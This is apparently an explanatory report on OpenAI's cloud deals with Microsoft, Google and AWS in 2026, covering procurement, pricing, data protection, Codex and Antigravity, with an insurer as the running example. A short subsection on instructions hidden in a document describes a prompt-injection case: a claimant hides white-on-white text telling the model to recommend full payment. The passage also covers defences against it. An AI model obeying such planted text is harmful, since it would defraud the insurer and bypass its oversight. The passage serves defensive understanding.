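The statement's "through 2030" may also be misleading, because the payments would stop once OpenAI reaches the cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that this will happen around 2028. PitchBook adds that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed.

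The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The joint statement does not mention AGI, but Ars Technica took these words as an apparent reference to the AGI clause, and Foley concluded that the clause was gone. They are almost certainly right about the payments, because the October agreement had made the payments last until the panel verified AGI, and no other term in it linked them to technical progress. The clause no longer matters for exclusivity, which has already ended.

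Part of the AGI provision may still apply. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030. The April statement covers the license for "models and products" but doesn't mention research. Unless the companies changed that term privately, Microsoft could still lose access to the research methods if the panel verifies AGI, years before its license to the models ends.

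Microsoft no longer risks losing OpenAI's payments early if AGI is declared, and OpenAI's total payments are now capped. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors on the April call that the predictability of the payments was "a real positive" for the company.

The statement doesn't specify which of OpenAI's revenue counts. In February, the two companies wrote that the arrangement "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If they kept that rule in April, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $20 of every $100 it receives from Google Cloud's sales of its models, until it reaches the cap.

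## How does a Google Cloud customer buy, run and secure an OpenAI model?

By late November 2026, Google's public documentation still didn't cover OpenAI's frontier models. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* have no entry for them up to 23 November. *Use partner models*, Google Cloud's guide to other developers' models, includes Claude, Mistral and Grok but not GPT-6.

The procedure for Claude is probably the best available guide to using GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud, because Claude is also a closed model that Google sells for another company. Google's documentation for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offers another comparison, but Google could set different steps for GPT-6 Astra. Claude and gpt-oss both run on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building AI applications, which replaced Vertex AI in April 2026.

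### Buying access

During the preview, the insurer from the earlier examples must first get Google's approval. Its administrator then grants two roles. The Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager role lets its holder enable a partner model in Model Garden, and the Agent Platform User role lets a person or program send prompts to that model.

The insurer can give the purchasing role to a manager and the prompting role to its claims program. Someone who stole the program's credentials could run up a bill on models the insurer already uses, but couldn't subscribe the insurer to new ones.

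The insurer may also have to loosen its own rules. Large companies often block Google services that their staff have no approved use for. Such a company has to allow the service that handles Marketplace purchases. If it also limits which models its staff may use, it has to add the new model to its list of approved models.

The manager then opens the model's page in Model Garden and enables it. This completes the purchase, but if the insurer pays by usage, it owes nothing yet. For some partner models, Google also sells *provisioned throughput*, which reserves capacity for a fixed fee so requests still go through when the system is overloaded. Google hasn't said whether it will offer this for OpenAI's models.

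### Following one claim through the system

Before the claims program sends a new claim to GPT-6 Astra for a draft reply, it gets an access token from Google. This is a temporary pass that identifies the program and is unrelated to tokens of text. The program doesn't need an OpenAI key, so the insurer has one less secret to store and protect.

The program sends the claim and the pass to a Google address that specifies the insurer's project, a location, the model's developer and the model. Google checks that the pass is valid and that the program has permission to use the model. Google's gateway, the system that receives requests, then forwards the claim to a machine running the model.

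Google says customers can switch between models, but they may have to change more than the model's name in their code. Claude and Gemini, for example, expect requests in different formats. Google hasn't published the format for GPT-6 Astra, but it already accepts OpenAI-style requests for Gemini and Meta's Muse models, so a program written for OpenAI's own API may need few changes to use Astra through Google Cloud.

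Where a request is processed matters more to a regulated business. With Google's *global* endpoint, any region that supports the model may process the request. A *multi-region* endpoint keeps it within a broad area such as the European Union, and a *regional* endpoint sends it to one named region. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, multi-region and regional endpoints cost 10% more than the global endpoint for the Claude models that Google runs, and regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models.

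If Google treats OpenAI's models the same way, an insurer that must process medical details within Germany couldn't use the newest ones, but an insurer that only has to keep processing within the EU could. Google Cloud warns that it stores partner-model data in the selected region but may process it elsewhere, depending on the model, so either insurer should ask where its data would be stored and where it would be processed. An administrator can block the global endpoint so that engineers don't select it by accident.

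The model's reply comes back through Google, which counts the tokens. At OpenAI's own prices, processing a claim of the length assumed earlier would cost 25 cents. Google adds the charge to the insurer's invoice.

Google Cloud can also log each request. The log, which became generally available on 30 October, records the model, region, token counts, delay and any error, but never the prompt or the reply. The insurer could use it to see which department ran up a large bill, but not what that department asked. Customers have to turn the log on, and Google supports it only for Gemini and Claude, so the preview's customers can't assume that it covers OpenAI's models.

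### What the protections prevent

Google promises five protections for the OpenAI models now and two more later. They address different risks, but the insurer would still have to guard against some serious ones itself.

Google's broadest promise is that prompts, context and outputs will stay within the customer's *data boundary*, the set of systems where Google may keep and process that customer's data. If Google keeps this promise, a claimant's medical history shouldn't end up on OpenAI's own servers or in another customer's project. The promise doesn't restrict the insurer's staff, who can still paste a reply into an email. The insurer also can't tell from the promise which country the data is in, because Google hasn't published how customers will set the boundary for these models.

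*VPC Service Controls* lets the insurer enforce part of the boundary itself. The insurer's administrator draws a perimeter around chosen projects and Google services, and Google refuses requests that cross it without permission. If a thief steals the claims program's pass and uses it from a home laptop, Google can reject the request because it comes from outside the perimeter, even though the pass is valid. The perimeter can also stop an employee from copying claims files into a personal Google Cloud project.

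However, the perimeter only covers Google's services, so an employee could still upload a file to an unrelated website unless the insurer's network blocks it. The perimeter also can't stop a badly designed claims program with permission to read every file from showing one claimant's records to another, because the data never crosses the perimeter.

According to Digital Matters, Google also places the models behind *isolated gateways*, presumably to keep requests to OpenAI's models apart from other traffic. This would reduce the risk that a fault elsewhere exposes them. Google hasn't said whether each customer gets its own gateway or all customers share one that is separate from the rest of Google's systems. These are quite different levels of protection, and the difference would matter to a bank comparing suppliers.

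*Audit logs* record who used a service and when. They let the insurer investigate misuse afterwards and show its regulator who had access, but they don't prevent misuse. They are only useful if somebody reads them, and even then misuse can be hard to spot, because an adjuster who looks up a neighbour's claim may leave the same kind of record as one doing their job.

Google's contractual promise not to train foundation models on prompts and outputs addresses a slower kind of leak, in which a model learns something from one customer's data and repeats it to another. Customers can't easily check that Google keeps this promise. It also doesn't stop Google from storing prompts for a time or letting staff read them while investigating misuse.

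#### Instructions hidden in a document

None of these protections stops *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A claimant could write in white letters on a white page that the model should recommend full payment. The request to the model would still come from an authorised program, stay inside the perimeter and produce a normal log entry.

The insurer's best defence is to limit what the model can do, for example by letting it draft a recommendation that an employee has to approve. Google also sells Model Armor, which screens prompts and replies for such attacks, and customers can connect it to the Claude models Google runs. Since 26 October, Google has let customers apply *semantic governance policies* to agents that use other companies' models, including agents that call models in one of OpenAI's request formats. These policies check the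 actions an agent tries to take, such as issuing a payment, against the customer's rules. They don't yet work when the model streams its reply, sending the text in pieces as it writes.

#### The two protections still to come

In October, Google promised zero data retention and Confidential Compute for OpenAI's models. There is no sign that either had arrived by 23 November, and Google's release notes don't mention them for these models. That omission is weak evidence, because the notes also leave out the version of Claude that Anthropic runs on Google Cloud, which has been on general sale since 22 October. A customer that needs either protection should get written confirmation from Google before sending real data.

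With *zero data retention*, the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after it has answered. Someone who broke into the provider's systems in March would find nothing from a claim the model read in January. The customer would still have to protect any copies it keeps.

*Confidential Compute* protects data while a computer is processing it. Companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in its memory to use it, and somebody who controls the computer could read it there. Confidential computing uses features of the chip to keep that memory encrypted or sealed off, even from the computer's administrator. It doesn't protect data from the software meant to handle it, so the program serving the model could still save a copy of each prompt.

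### Spending a commitment before the deadline

OpenAI's models can look free because their usage counts towards Google spend commitments. Suppose a firm has committed to spend $10 million with Google Cloud and has $3 million left to spend shortly before the deadline. It has no other plans for the money, and its contract requires it to pay any shortfall.

If the firm does nothing, it pays Google the $3 million and gets nothing for it. If it uses $1.5 million of OpenAI's models through Google Cloud, it still pays $3 million in total, of which $1.5 million is for the models and $1.5 million is for the remaining shortfall.

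| What the firm does | Already spent | OpenAI usage | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing more | $7m | none | $3m | $10m |
| Buys through Google, and all of it counts | $7m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $10m |
| Buys through Google, but only $0.5m counts | $7m | $1.5m | $2.5m | $11m |
| Buys directly from OpenAI | $7m | $1.5m | $3m | $11.5m |

The third row matters because cloud contracts often limit how much of a commitment a customer can meet with Marketplace purchases. Suppose this firm's limit is 25%, or $2.5 million, and it has already used $2 million on other companies' software. Only $500,000 of its OpenAI usage would count, and the purchase would add $1 million to its total bill. Neither Digital Matters nor Pogorelec reports whether Google applies such a limit to OpenAI usage. The firm would need to check its contract and ask whether Google treats OpenAI's models as ordinary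 Marketplace products.

It also has to use the models before the deadline. At 25 cents a claim, spending $1.5 million would mean having GPT-6 Astra read 6 million claims, which would take the insurer five years at 100,000 claims a month. A firm that discovers a large shortfall in the last quarter is unlikely to fill it with ordinary usage, unless Google lets it pay for capacity in advance. Filling it would be even harder during the preview, when customers may only develop and test, as EconoTimes reported.

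Even if the whole purchase counts toward the firm's spending commitment, it uses $1.5 million that the firm could have spent on something else from Google, such as moving an old database that it will have to move next year anyway. If its contract lets it carry unspent money into the next year, the firm has even less reason to hurry.

OpenAI usage also qualifies for Google's Flexible Savings Plans, which Pogorelec describes as lower token prices across several developers' models in return for a monthly spending commitment. A customer could presumably switch from GPT-6.1 Sol to Gemini and keep the discount. But the plan adds a new spending commitment, which is risky for a firm already struggling to meet an existing one.

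### Who runs the models and watches for misuse

Google's two versions of Claude show why it matters which company operates a model. Both run on Google's machines, and customers log in with Google credentials and get a Google invoice for either one, but a different company handles the data for each.

In the version Google manages, Google is the *data processor*, meaning it handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Google also sets the usage limits and decides when to retire a model and how long data stays in its systems. In the version Anthropic manages, Anthropic processes the data, and customers get the full Claude API, with new models and features at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

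| | Claude managed by Google | Claude managed by Anthropic | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes the data | Google | Anthropic | Not stated, but probably Google |
| Features | Several missing | Full Claude API | List not published |
| Who sends the invoice | Google | Google | Google |

The Google-managed version doesn't support Anthropic's file storage, its tool for running code, or the API for sending large batches of requests at a discount, so a start-up building a coding agent might well choose Anthropic's version. The insurer would probably choose Google's, because its auditors have already approved Google as a processor and would have to review Anthropic separately. Google Cloud also advertises that the Claude models on its platform meet the requirements of HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.

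OpenAI and Google haven't said who operates OpenAI's models on Google Cloud, but it is probably Google. Google promises that OpenAI prompts will stay within the customer's data boundary. Similarly, it recommends the Claude it manages to customers who want "in-boundary data processing", a phrase it doesn't use for Anthropic's version. Google also processes the requests when a developer connects Codex to its cloud. If Google does operate the models, customers moving from OpenAI's own API should check that every feature they use is available, because some may be missing or arrive later, as with Claude.

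Whoever operates the models also has to decide who monitors them for misuse, such as a customer using GPT-6 Astra to write malware. OpenAI wants to know about misuse because the model is its own, and Google does because it happens on Google's machines. For partner models in general, Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts or the models' replies with third parties. If that promise covers OpenAI's models, OpenAI couldn't read suspicious requests itself, so Google would have to do the monitoring or run OpenAI's detection software for it. Neither company has explained how they divide this work.

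If a company such as Box offers the models to its own customers, as Box plans to, and one user breaks the rules, Google may act against the company's whole project and cut off all its other users. On 11 November, Google made generally available a set of labels that let a reseller attach an anonymous user identifier to each request, so that Google can trace a violation to one user. The labels work for Gemini and for Veo, Google's video model, but Google hasn't announced them for OpenAI's models.

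Zero data retention would make investigations harder, because the operator would have no old prompts to examine. For the Claude models that Google manages, Anthropic recommends that customers keep their own logs for at least 30 days, partly to investigate possible misuse. An OpenAI customer would be wise to do the same. Without logs, Box would have little evidence to show Google that one user, and not Box, had sent the offending requests.

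## What does the deal offer developers who use Codex or Antigravity?

Developers in Google Cloud's private preview can already use Codex with OpenAI's models. Google has also promised to add OpenAI's frontier models to Antigravity, but there is no sign that it had done so by early December 2026.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent combines a model with ordinary software, and the two can run in different places. The model can only read and write text, so it can't open a file or run a program itself. The surrounding software, often called a *harness*, sends the model a request and some code, carries out the edits or commands in the reply, and sends back the results. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished.

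Codex's harness runs on the developer's own computer, according to HKU SPACE's *Set up OpenAI ChatGPT Codex with LiteLLM on Amazon ECS*, a guide to using Codex with Amazon's cloud. Pogorelec reports that developers connect their local copies of Codex to the model when Google runs it, so the harness still runs on their computers.

Suppose the insurer's claims program rejects every claim dated 29 February. A developer with access to Google's preview opens Codex on a laptop and asks it to fix the bug.

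1. Codex adds its built-in instructions and a list of available tools to the request, and sends everything to Google Cloud.
2. GPT-6 Astra, running on Google's machines, replies with a command to search the project for code that handles dates. Codex runs the search on the laptop.
3. Codex sends the results to Google, including 200 lines from a file that checks dates. The code gives February 28 days in every year, and the model replies with a correction.
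4. Codex edits the file and runs the project's tests, both on the laptop. One test fails, so Codex sends the error message to Google.
5. The model replies with a second correction. Codex applies it, the tests pass, and the developer reviews the change.

The project stays on the laptop, but Google receives all the code the model reads and the output of the commands. If the failed test used a real claimant's record and printed it in the error message, the record would go to Google too.

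Google's data protections cover the request once it reaches Google's systems, but they can't stop a command on the developer's laptop from deleting the wrong folder. To guard against that, the developer relies on Codex's *sandbox*, which restricts what commands can do, and on settings that make Codex ask for approval before it acts.

This back and forth costs money, because Codex may have to resend much of the earlier conversation with each request. Suppose the fix takes ten requests, and the model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 each time. At OpenAI's own prices, that would cost $3.50 with GPT-6 Astra or 70 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, before any discount for repeated text.

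A developer who signs in to Codex with a ChatGPT subscription gets a usage allowance instead of paying for each token. A company whose developers stay within their allowances could therefore pay more by moving to Google, even if Google charges the same token prices as OpenAI. It would have to weigh the extra cost against the value of using up a Google spend commitment.

### What "Codex workflows" means

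OpenAI announced that it was bringing "Codex agentic workflows" into Google's Model Garden. Google runs only the model that the Codex desktop app or command-line tool calls, and does not host Codex itself.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a list of the Codex features that work on Google Cloud. The closest comparison is Codex on Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon opened to all Bedrock customers in June 2026. The middle column of the table below comes mostly from OpenAI's help page *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* and applies only to Amazon.

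| Codex feature | With Amazon Bedrock | With Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app and command-line tool | Works | Works, in private preview |
| Extension for the VS Code editor | Works | Not confirmed |
| Connections to outside tools through MCP | May be limited | Not confirmed |
| Cloud agents, including those for code review and security | Not available | Not confirmed |
| Image generation and voice input | Not available | Not confirmed |
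| Cloud plugin store | Not available | Not confirmed |
| Cloud configuration and policies | Not available | Not confirmed |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to other software, such as the insurer's bug tracker.

OpenAI says the missing features depend on services it hosts itself. Google's customers will probably lack most of these features too, at least at first, because Google would replace only OpenAI's model service and not the rest of OpenAI's cloud. The biggest loss may be the cloud agents, which can keep working on a long task after the developer closes the laptop, whereas local Codex needs the laptop to stay on.

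The missing policy controls would matter more to the insurer's security staff. If they couldn't set rules for Codex through OpenAI's cloud, they would need another way to enforce those rules on every developer's machine.

Vaughan reports in *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA* that web search doesn't work on Bedrock either. The model can still fix the date bug, which requires only the code. But Codex could be much less useful for updating a program to work with a software library released last month, unless the developer supplies the documentation.

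Connecting Codex to Bedrock takes little work. Vaughan describes editing a settings file to specify the model, provider and region. The change for Google is probably similar. However, an outdated version of Codex can ignore the Bedrock setting, and if the laptop still has an OpenAI login, the insurer's code might go to OpenAI without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Configure Codex with Amazon Bedrock* tells developers to open Codex's status screen and confirm which provider it is using. Google's preview customers would be wise to do the same.

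They should also ask what the ban on production use means for a coding agent. Fixing the date bug is development, but the insurer will then run the corrected code in its live claims system. Google may mean only that a live system can't call the model, which would allow the insurer to run the corrected code, but the insurer should confirm this before relying on the preview for everyday programming.

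### Antigravity and its models

Google announced Antigravity in November 2025, the month it introduced Gemini 3, according to Morange. In Antigravity, a developer describes a task, selects a model from a menu below the prompt box, and lets an agent work through the steps.

In Antigravity, the selected model does the main reasoning. But according to a reply in *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Antigravity always uses Gemini models for some background jobs, such as indexing the project's code and controlling a web browser.

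If Google keeps this design for OpenAI's models, a developer who uses GPT-6 Astra to fix the date bug would also be using Gemini. Gemini would index the claims program, Astra would write the correction, and Gemini might then use the claims form in a browser to check that it accepts 29 February. A company that has approved OpenAI's models but not Gemini would need to know this before letting its developers use Antigravity.

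Google has included other developers' models in Antigravity almost from the beginning. Google's *Models*, an early documentation page, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss alongside Gemini 3 Pro. PulseAugur's *Antigravity AI platform in 2026 offers Gemini, Claude, and GPT models* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the menu in May 2026 included Claude 4.6 models and still had gpt-oss 120B. Google Cloud customers got the Claude 5.5 models in October.

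OpenAI's frontier models would therefore fill a gap in Antigravity's model menu. A developer who now has to leave Antigravity to use GPT-6 Astra could try it there on the same project as Gemini and Claude. Comparing them would be fairly easy, although a change of model takes effect only after the agent finishes its current turn.

Many companies may already have Antigravity. Google included it in eligible subscriptions to its Gemini Enterprise app in August 2026, with controls that let administrators limit spending, according to Morange. Google hasn't said whether those subscriptions will cover OpenAI's models or whether customers will pay extra, and it hasn't named the OpenAI models it plans to add.

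Developers have reason to be careful about depending on another company's model in Antigravity. Several users complained in another thread on Google's forum, *Are the non gemini models missing for anyone else?*, that every model except Gemini had disappeared. One wrote that they could no longer continue conversations that had used Claude, even with a Gemini model. Another said the models had disappeared even on Google's expensive AI Ultra plan.

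The thread is undated, and the users don't know why the models disappeared. It could have been a fault, and Google offered Claude in Antigravity in October 2026, so the thread is poor evidence that Google would remove OpenAI's models on purpose. Whatever the cause, the users couldn't fix the problem themselves, because Google decides what appears in the menu.

### OpenAI's tool or Google's

A developer could eventually use the same OpenAI model through Codex or Antigravity and pay Google either way. The main difference is which company controls the software around the model.

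| | Codex, with Google running the model | Antigravity, with an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability in early December 2026 | Private preview, possibly wider | Promised, with no sign of release |
| Who writes the agent's built-in instructions | OpenAI | Google |
| Who designs the interface | OpenAI | Google |
| Who sells the model and sends the bill | Google | Google |
| Who processes the prompts and replies | Google | Probably Google |
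| Who can see how developers use the tool | Mainly OpenAI, if it collects this data | Mainly Google, if it collects this data |

The built-in instructions can affect the result even when the model is the same. They might require the model to read the tests before editing anything, or to make the smallest change that works. The harness also determines how much of the project the model receives. In the date example, one tool might send only the 200 lines that check dates, while another also sends the code that calculates payment deadlines. The same mistake appears in that code, and the model can fix it there only if it receives the code.

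GPT-6 Astra may well work better in Codex than in Antigravity at first, because OpenAI can design Codex and its models together, while Google has to make Antigravity work with models from several companies. But Antigravity's browser control could catch a mistake that the project's tests miss. The insurer could compare the tools with a fairly small test, giving both the same 20 old bugs and counting how many each one fixes.

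The insurer's contract for Codex is with Google, but its developers use OpenAI's app every day, learning its commands and seeing its new features there. If the insurer later decides to buy directly from OpenAI, its developers can keep the same tool and change a few settings. Vaughan says developers can save separate profiles for Bedrock and OpenAI and switch between them. If Google's connection supports profiles too, the insurer could use Google for its claims code and OpenAI for projects that contain nothing sensitive.

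In Antigravity, the insurer could replace OpenAI's model with Gemini or Claude, and its developers would hardly have to change how they work. Leaving Google would be harder, because the developers would need to learn another tool. A company that expects to keep changing models might prefer Antigravity, while one that expects to change clouds would be better off with Codex.

Usage data is harder to assign to one company. If Google keeps its promise about the customer's data boundary, OpenAI shouldn't receive the prompts that Codex sends to Google. But OpenAI's app could still record other useful information, such as when a developer rejects the model's first correction and rewrites it by hand, because that happens in Codex on the laptop. Google might be able to infer it from the next request. In Antigravity, Google's software could record it directly. Neither company has explained what it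 will collect under this deal, so customers who care about this should ask about data from the app as well as prompts.

Getting help could also be more complicated with Codex than with Antigravity. On Bedrock, OpenAI handles problems with the Codex app, and AWS handles permissions, billing and failed model requests. Google and OpenAI would probably divide support similarly. If Codex stopped halfway through a bug fix, a developer might have to find out whether the app or the model service had failed before knowing which company to contact. Antigravity users would know to contact Google.

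### How many people use the two tools

Codex had more than 4 million weekly users on 28 April 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure includes people who use it for research, documents and other work besides programming.

gentic.news' *Google Cloud vs OpenAI* gives a later figure of 5 million weekly users on 13 June, up 400% since the start of the year, which would mean about 1 million in January. The number is plausible, given OpenAI's figure six weeks earlier, but the page is an unreliable source. It also dates a funding round that OpenAI completed in October 2024 to June 2026.

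Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for Antigravity, so we can't reliably tell which tool is more popular. Even the later Codex figure was almost six months old by December, and it predates the Google deal. Neither company has published the number of developers who use Codex through Google Cloud. That number is probably still small if Google has kept the preview to selected customers.

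## How does OpenAI's offer differ between Azure, AWS and Google Cloud?

In early December 2026, Azure was selling OpenAI's newest models for production use. AWS sold slightly older models but a wider range of OpenAI's other products. Google Cloud probably still offered the models only for testing, and only to businesses Google had approved.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable OpenAI model confirmed | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
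| Stage of release for that model | General availability | General availability | Private preview, possibly wider |
| Smaller models confirmed | GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-6 Sol and Luna for security work | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Codex using models on that cloud | Not confirmed | General availability | Private preview, possibly wider |
| Service for building or using agents | Foundry Agent Service | Bedrock Managed Agents, in public preview | OpenAI models promised in Antigravity and the Gemini Agent |
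| Price against OpenAI's own | Same for global processing, 10% to 20% more within a chosen zone | Same for GPT-5.6 | Not published |
| US government regions | None listed for GPT-6.2 | GovCloud | Not published |
| Counts towards a spend commitment | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Who runs the models | Microsoft | Amazon | Probably Google |

Features listed as "not confirmed" may still be available. For example, Microsoft doesn't mention Codex in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, but Codex can use models from other providers, so Azure customers may want to ask before ruling it out.

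### What Azure sells

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, which now includes the older Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's catalogue entry for GPT-6.1 Sol, *gpt-6.1-sol*, lists the model under "Direct from Azure". Microsoft manages the models in this group itself and sells them under a single licence, with one bill and one support service. The insurer's auditors would therefore know which company runs the model, whereas Google hasn't yet told its customers who runs it on Google Cloud. Because Microsoft sells the models as part of Azure, spending on them probably counts towards Azure spend commitments, but a customer would need to check its contract to be sure.

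Microsoft (2026) made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generally available on 17 November, the day OpenAI released them. Customers can choose between three ways of running them:

- *Global Standard* lets Microsoft process a request in any of 28 Azure regions. It costs the same as buying from OpenAI.
- *Data Zone Standard* keeps processing within the United States, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region. It costs 10% more in the US zone and 20% more in the other two.
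- *Global Provisioned Throughput* reserves capacity for a customer with heavy, steady use.

The insurer's 100,000 claims a month would cost $20,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra at the global price, or $24,000 if they stay in the EU zone. The EU price is still $1,000 less than the older GPT-6 Astra would cost at OpenAI's own prices. Azure also charges double for input and 50% more for output on long requests, so a program that reads whole case histories at once could cost much more.

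When Microsoft launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it offered only global processing and a US zone, so an insurer that had to keep medical details within the EU couldn't have used either option. Microsoft offered GPT-6.2 in the EU zone from the start.

Azure customers can also save money by *caching* text they send repeatedly, such as the insurer's instructions for reading a claim. The system stores the text once, and later requests that reuse it cost much less. The stored text expires after 30 minutes by default, but customers can pay twice as much to store it for 12 hours. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the 12-hour option saves money only if the insurer would otherwise have to store the text at least three times in that period. A program that handles claims all day would keep the 30-minute copy in use, while one that runs for ten minutes every two hours would probably save money with the 12-hour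 option.

Microsoft directs customers who want to build agents to the Foundry Agent Service, where an agent can use GPT-6 Astra to carry out tasks across several applications.

### Do new models reach Azure first?

The April 2026 agreement normally requires OpenAI's products to ship first on Azure. Launches since then mostly fit that requirement, although in the best-documented case Azure got the product only shortly before AWS.

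| Model | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Limited access on 3 September, then probably general availability on 4 September | General availability on 8 September | Private preview on 21 October |
| GPT-6 Luna | Presented to customers on 22 September | Available for security work by 1 December, earlier dates unclear | Private preview on 21 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General availability on 17 November | No clear evidence by 5 December | No clear evidence by 5 December |

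GPT-6 Astra offers the best comparison of the three clouds because its availability dates are known for each. OpenAI released it on 3 September to customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and planned to widen access in stages, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Microsoft began giving selected Azure customers access the same day.

General availability on Azure seems to have followed almost at once. The web address of Microsoft's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026), includes the words "now generally available", and the file name of one of its pictures refers to all customers. Microsoft last edited the announcement on 4 September. These are small clues, and the announcement's description still refers to limited access. But if they are right, Azure made the model generally available four days before AWS did, and first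 gave anyone access five days before AWS.

A wait of four or five days would hardly matter to the insurer, which would need weeks to test a new model on old claims, but it might matter to a company whose coding assistant competes with products that use Azure. Google's private preview began 48 days after Azure's first release, although much of that delay came before OpenAI and Google had announced any deal.

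The GPT-6.2 launch favoured Microsoft more. By 5 December, Azure customers had been able to use the new Astra for 18 days, but there was still no clear evidence that AWS offered it. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AWS customers could build with "Astra and our other frontier models" but didn't give a version number. If AWS had only GPT-6 Astra, its customers were paying more per token for an older model.

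These dates can't show whether the contract caused Azure's lead. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for years and may be quicker at preparing a new one. Or AWS may have had GPT-6 Astra ready on 3 September and waited because OpenAI had promised to launch on Azure first. Neither AWS nor OpenAI has said which explanation is right.

AWS opened GPT-5.6 to all customers on 9 July, but without a reliable date for Azure, that launch isn't evidence for or against the promise. The same goes for the specialist cybersecurity models that AWS began offering in August. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that Azure had the latest Astra models no later than any other cloud.

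### How AWS's range grew

AWS began offering OpenAI's frontier models on 28 April 2026, the day after Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. Adding a model to a cloud takes more than a day, so Amazon and OpenAI must have prepared the launch before the exclusivity ended. They had been working together publicly since February.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS added | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI models, Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents | Limited preview |
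| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | General availability |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General availability |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive security work | Eligible customers |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | General availability |
| About 1 October | Bedrock Managed Agents | Public preview |
| November | ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace | On sale |
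| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna for defensive security work | Eligible customers |

The April preview was meant to include GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* names GPT-5.4 as the model already available, so GPT-5.5 may have arrived during the preview. By June, AWS was selling both.

AWS customers pay for what they use. AWS promised no charge per developer and no minimum commitment (*OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*, 2026). A firm could therefore give Codex to 200 programmers and pay almost nothing for the 150 who rarely open it. Amazon (2026) charges OpenAI's own rates for GPT-5.6 and counts that usage towards AWS spend commitments.

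AWS also promised in June to process requests within the region a customer selects. For an insurer that must keep medical details in Germany, this could work better than Azure's EU zone, where Microsoft may process them in another member state. The insurer would still have to check that AWS offers the model it wants in Frankfurt, because AWS doesn't have to sell every model in every region.

OpenAI also made the June models available in GovCloud, the separate AWS regions for US government agencies and companies that handle their sensitive data. That gave AWS a clear advantage with these customers over Google, which hasn't named any regions for OpenAI's frontier models. This doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra is also in GovCloud. Microsoft has a separate government cloud too, but its US data zone for GPT-6.2 is an ordinary commercial service.

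Amazon advertises "zero operator access" for GPT-5.6, meaning the hardware stops even Amazon's own staff from reading customers' data on the chip. Google has promised Confidential Compute, which addresses much the same risk, for OpenAI's models but has not yet delivered it. AWS customers can use GPT-6 Astra without agreeing to share their data with OpenAI.

AWS also won't retire GPT-6 Astra before 8 September 2027, according to its technical page *GPT-6 Astra*. That helps companies in regulated industries, such as insurers, which may need months to test a model and get its use approved, and would have to repeat much of that work if AWS replaced the model sooner.

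#### Security models and help from engineers

AWS customers can also apply for OpenAI's Daybreak models, which look for weaknesses in software. OpenAI restricts access because attackers could use the models to find the same weaknesses. Daybreak Red includes a model trained specifically for security work, which customers can use to search their own applications for exploitable flaws. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work.

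JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models on AWS to attack its own systems in controlled tests, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential industries that want to use these models, which would be enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each. The credits expire on 31 March 2027.

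The two companies also send engineers to work together inside a customer's AWS systems. This could help a hospital group that has bought access to a model but has nobody who can connect it to patient records. The Google announcement included no comparable arrangement.

Unlike these services, ChatGPT Enterprise is a finished application for employees. Bedrock, for example, supplies models to a company's own programs. According to AWS, its customers can set ChatGPT Work to run GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. OpenAI and Google have announced a similar connection to Google Cloud for Codex, but not for ChatGPT Work.

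### Bedrock Managed Agents

Amazon and OpenAI jointly developed Bedrock Managed Agents for companies that want an agent to work on long tasks but don't want to build all the surrounding software themselves. It was still in public preview on 1 December 2026.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the service has three main parts: an OpenAI model, the harness from Codex, and Amazon's AgentCore, which provides the computers where the agent runs. The agent can keep running for days because the harness runs inside AWS rather than on a developer's laptop.

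Suppose the insurer uses the service to handle a claim for a flooded house. The agent reads the claim on Monday and requests a builder's estimate from the policyholder. The estimate arrives on Thursday. The service restores the agent's context from Monday, and the harness sends it to the model with the estimate. The model generates a request to read the policy, and AWS checks whether this agent has permission to open the file. If so, the agent reads the policy, drafts an offer and waits for an employee to approve it.

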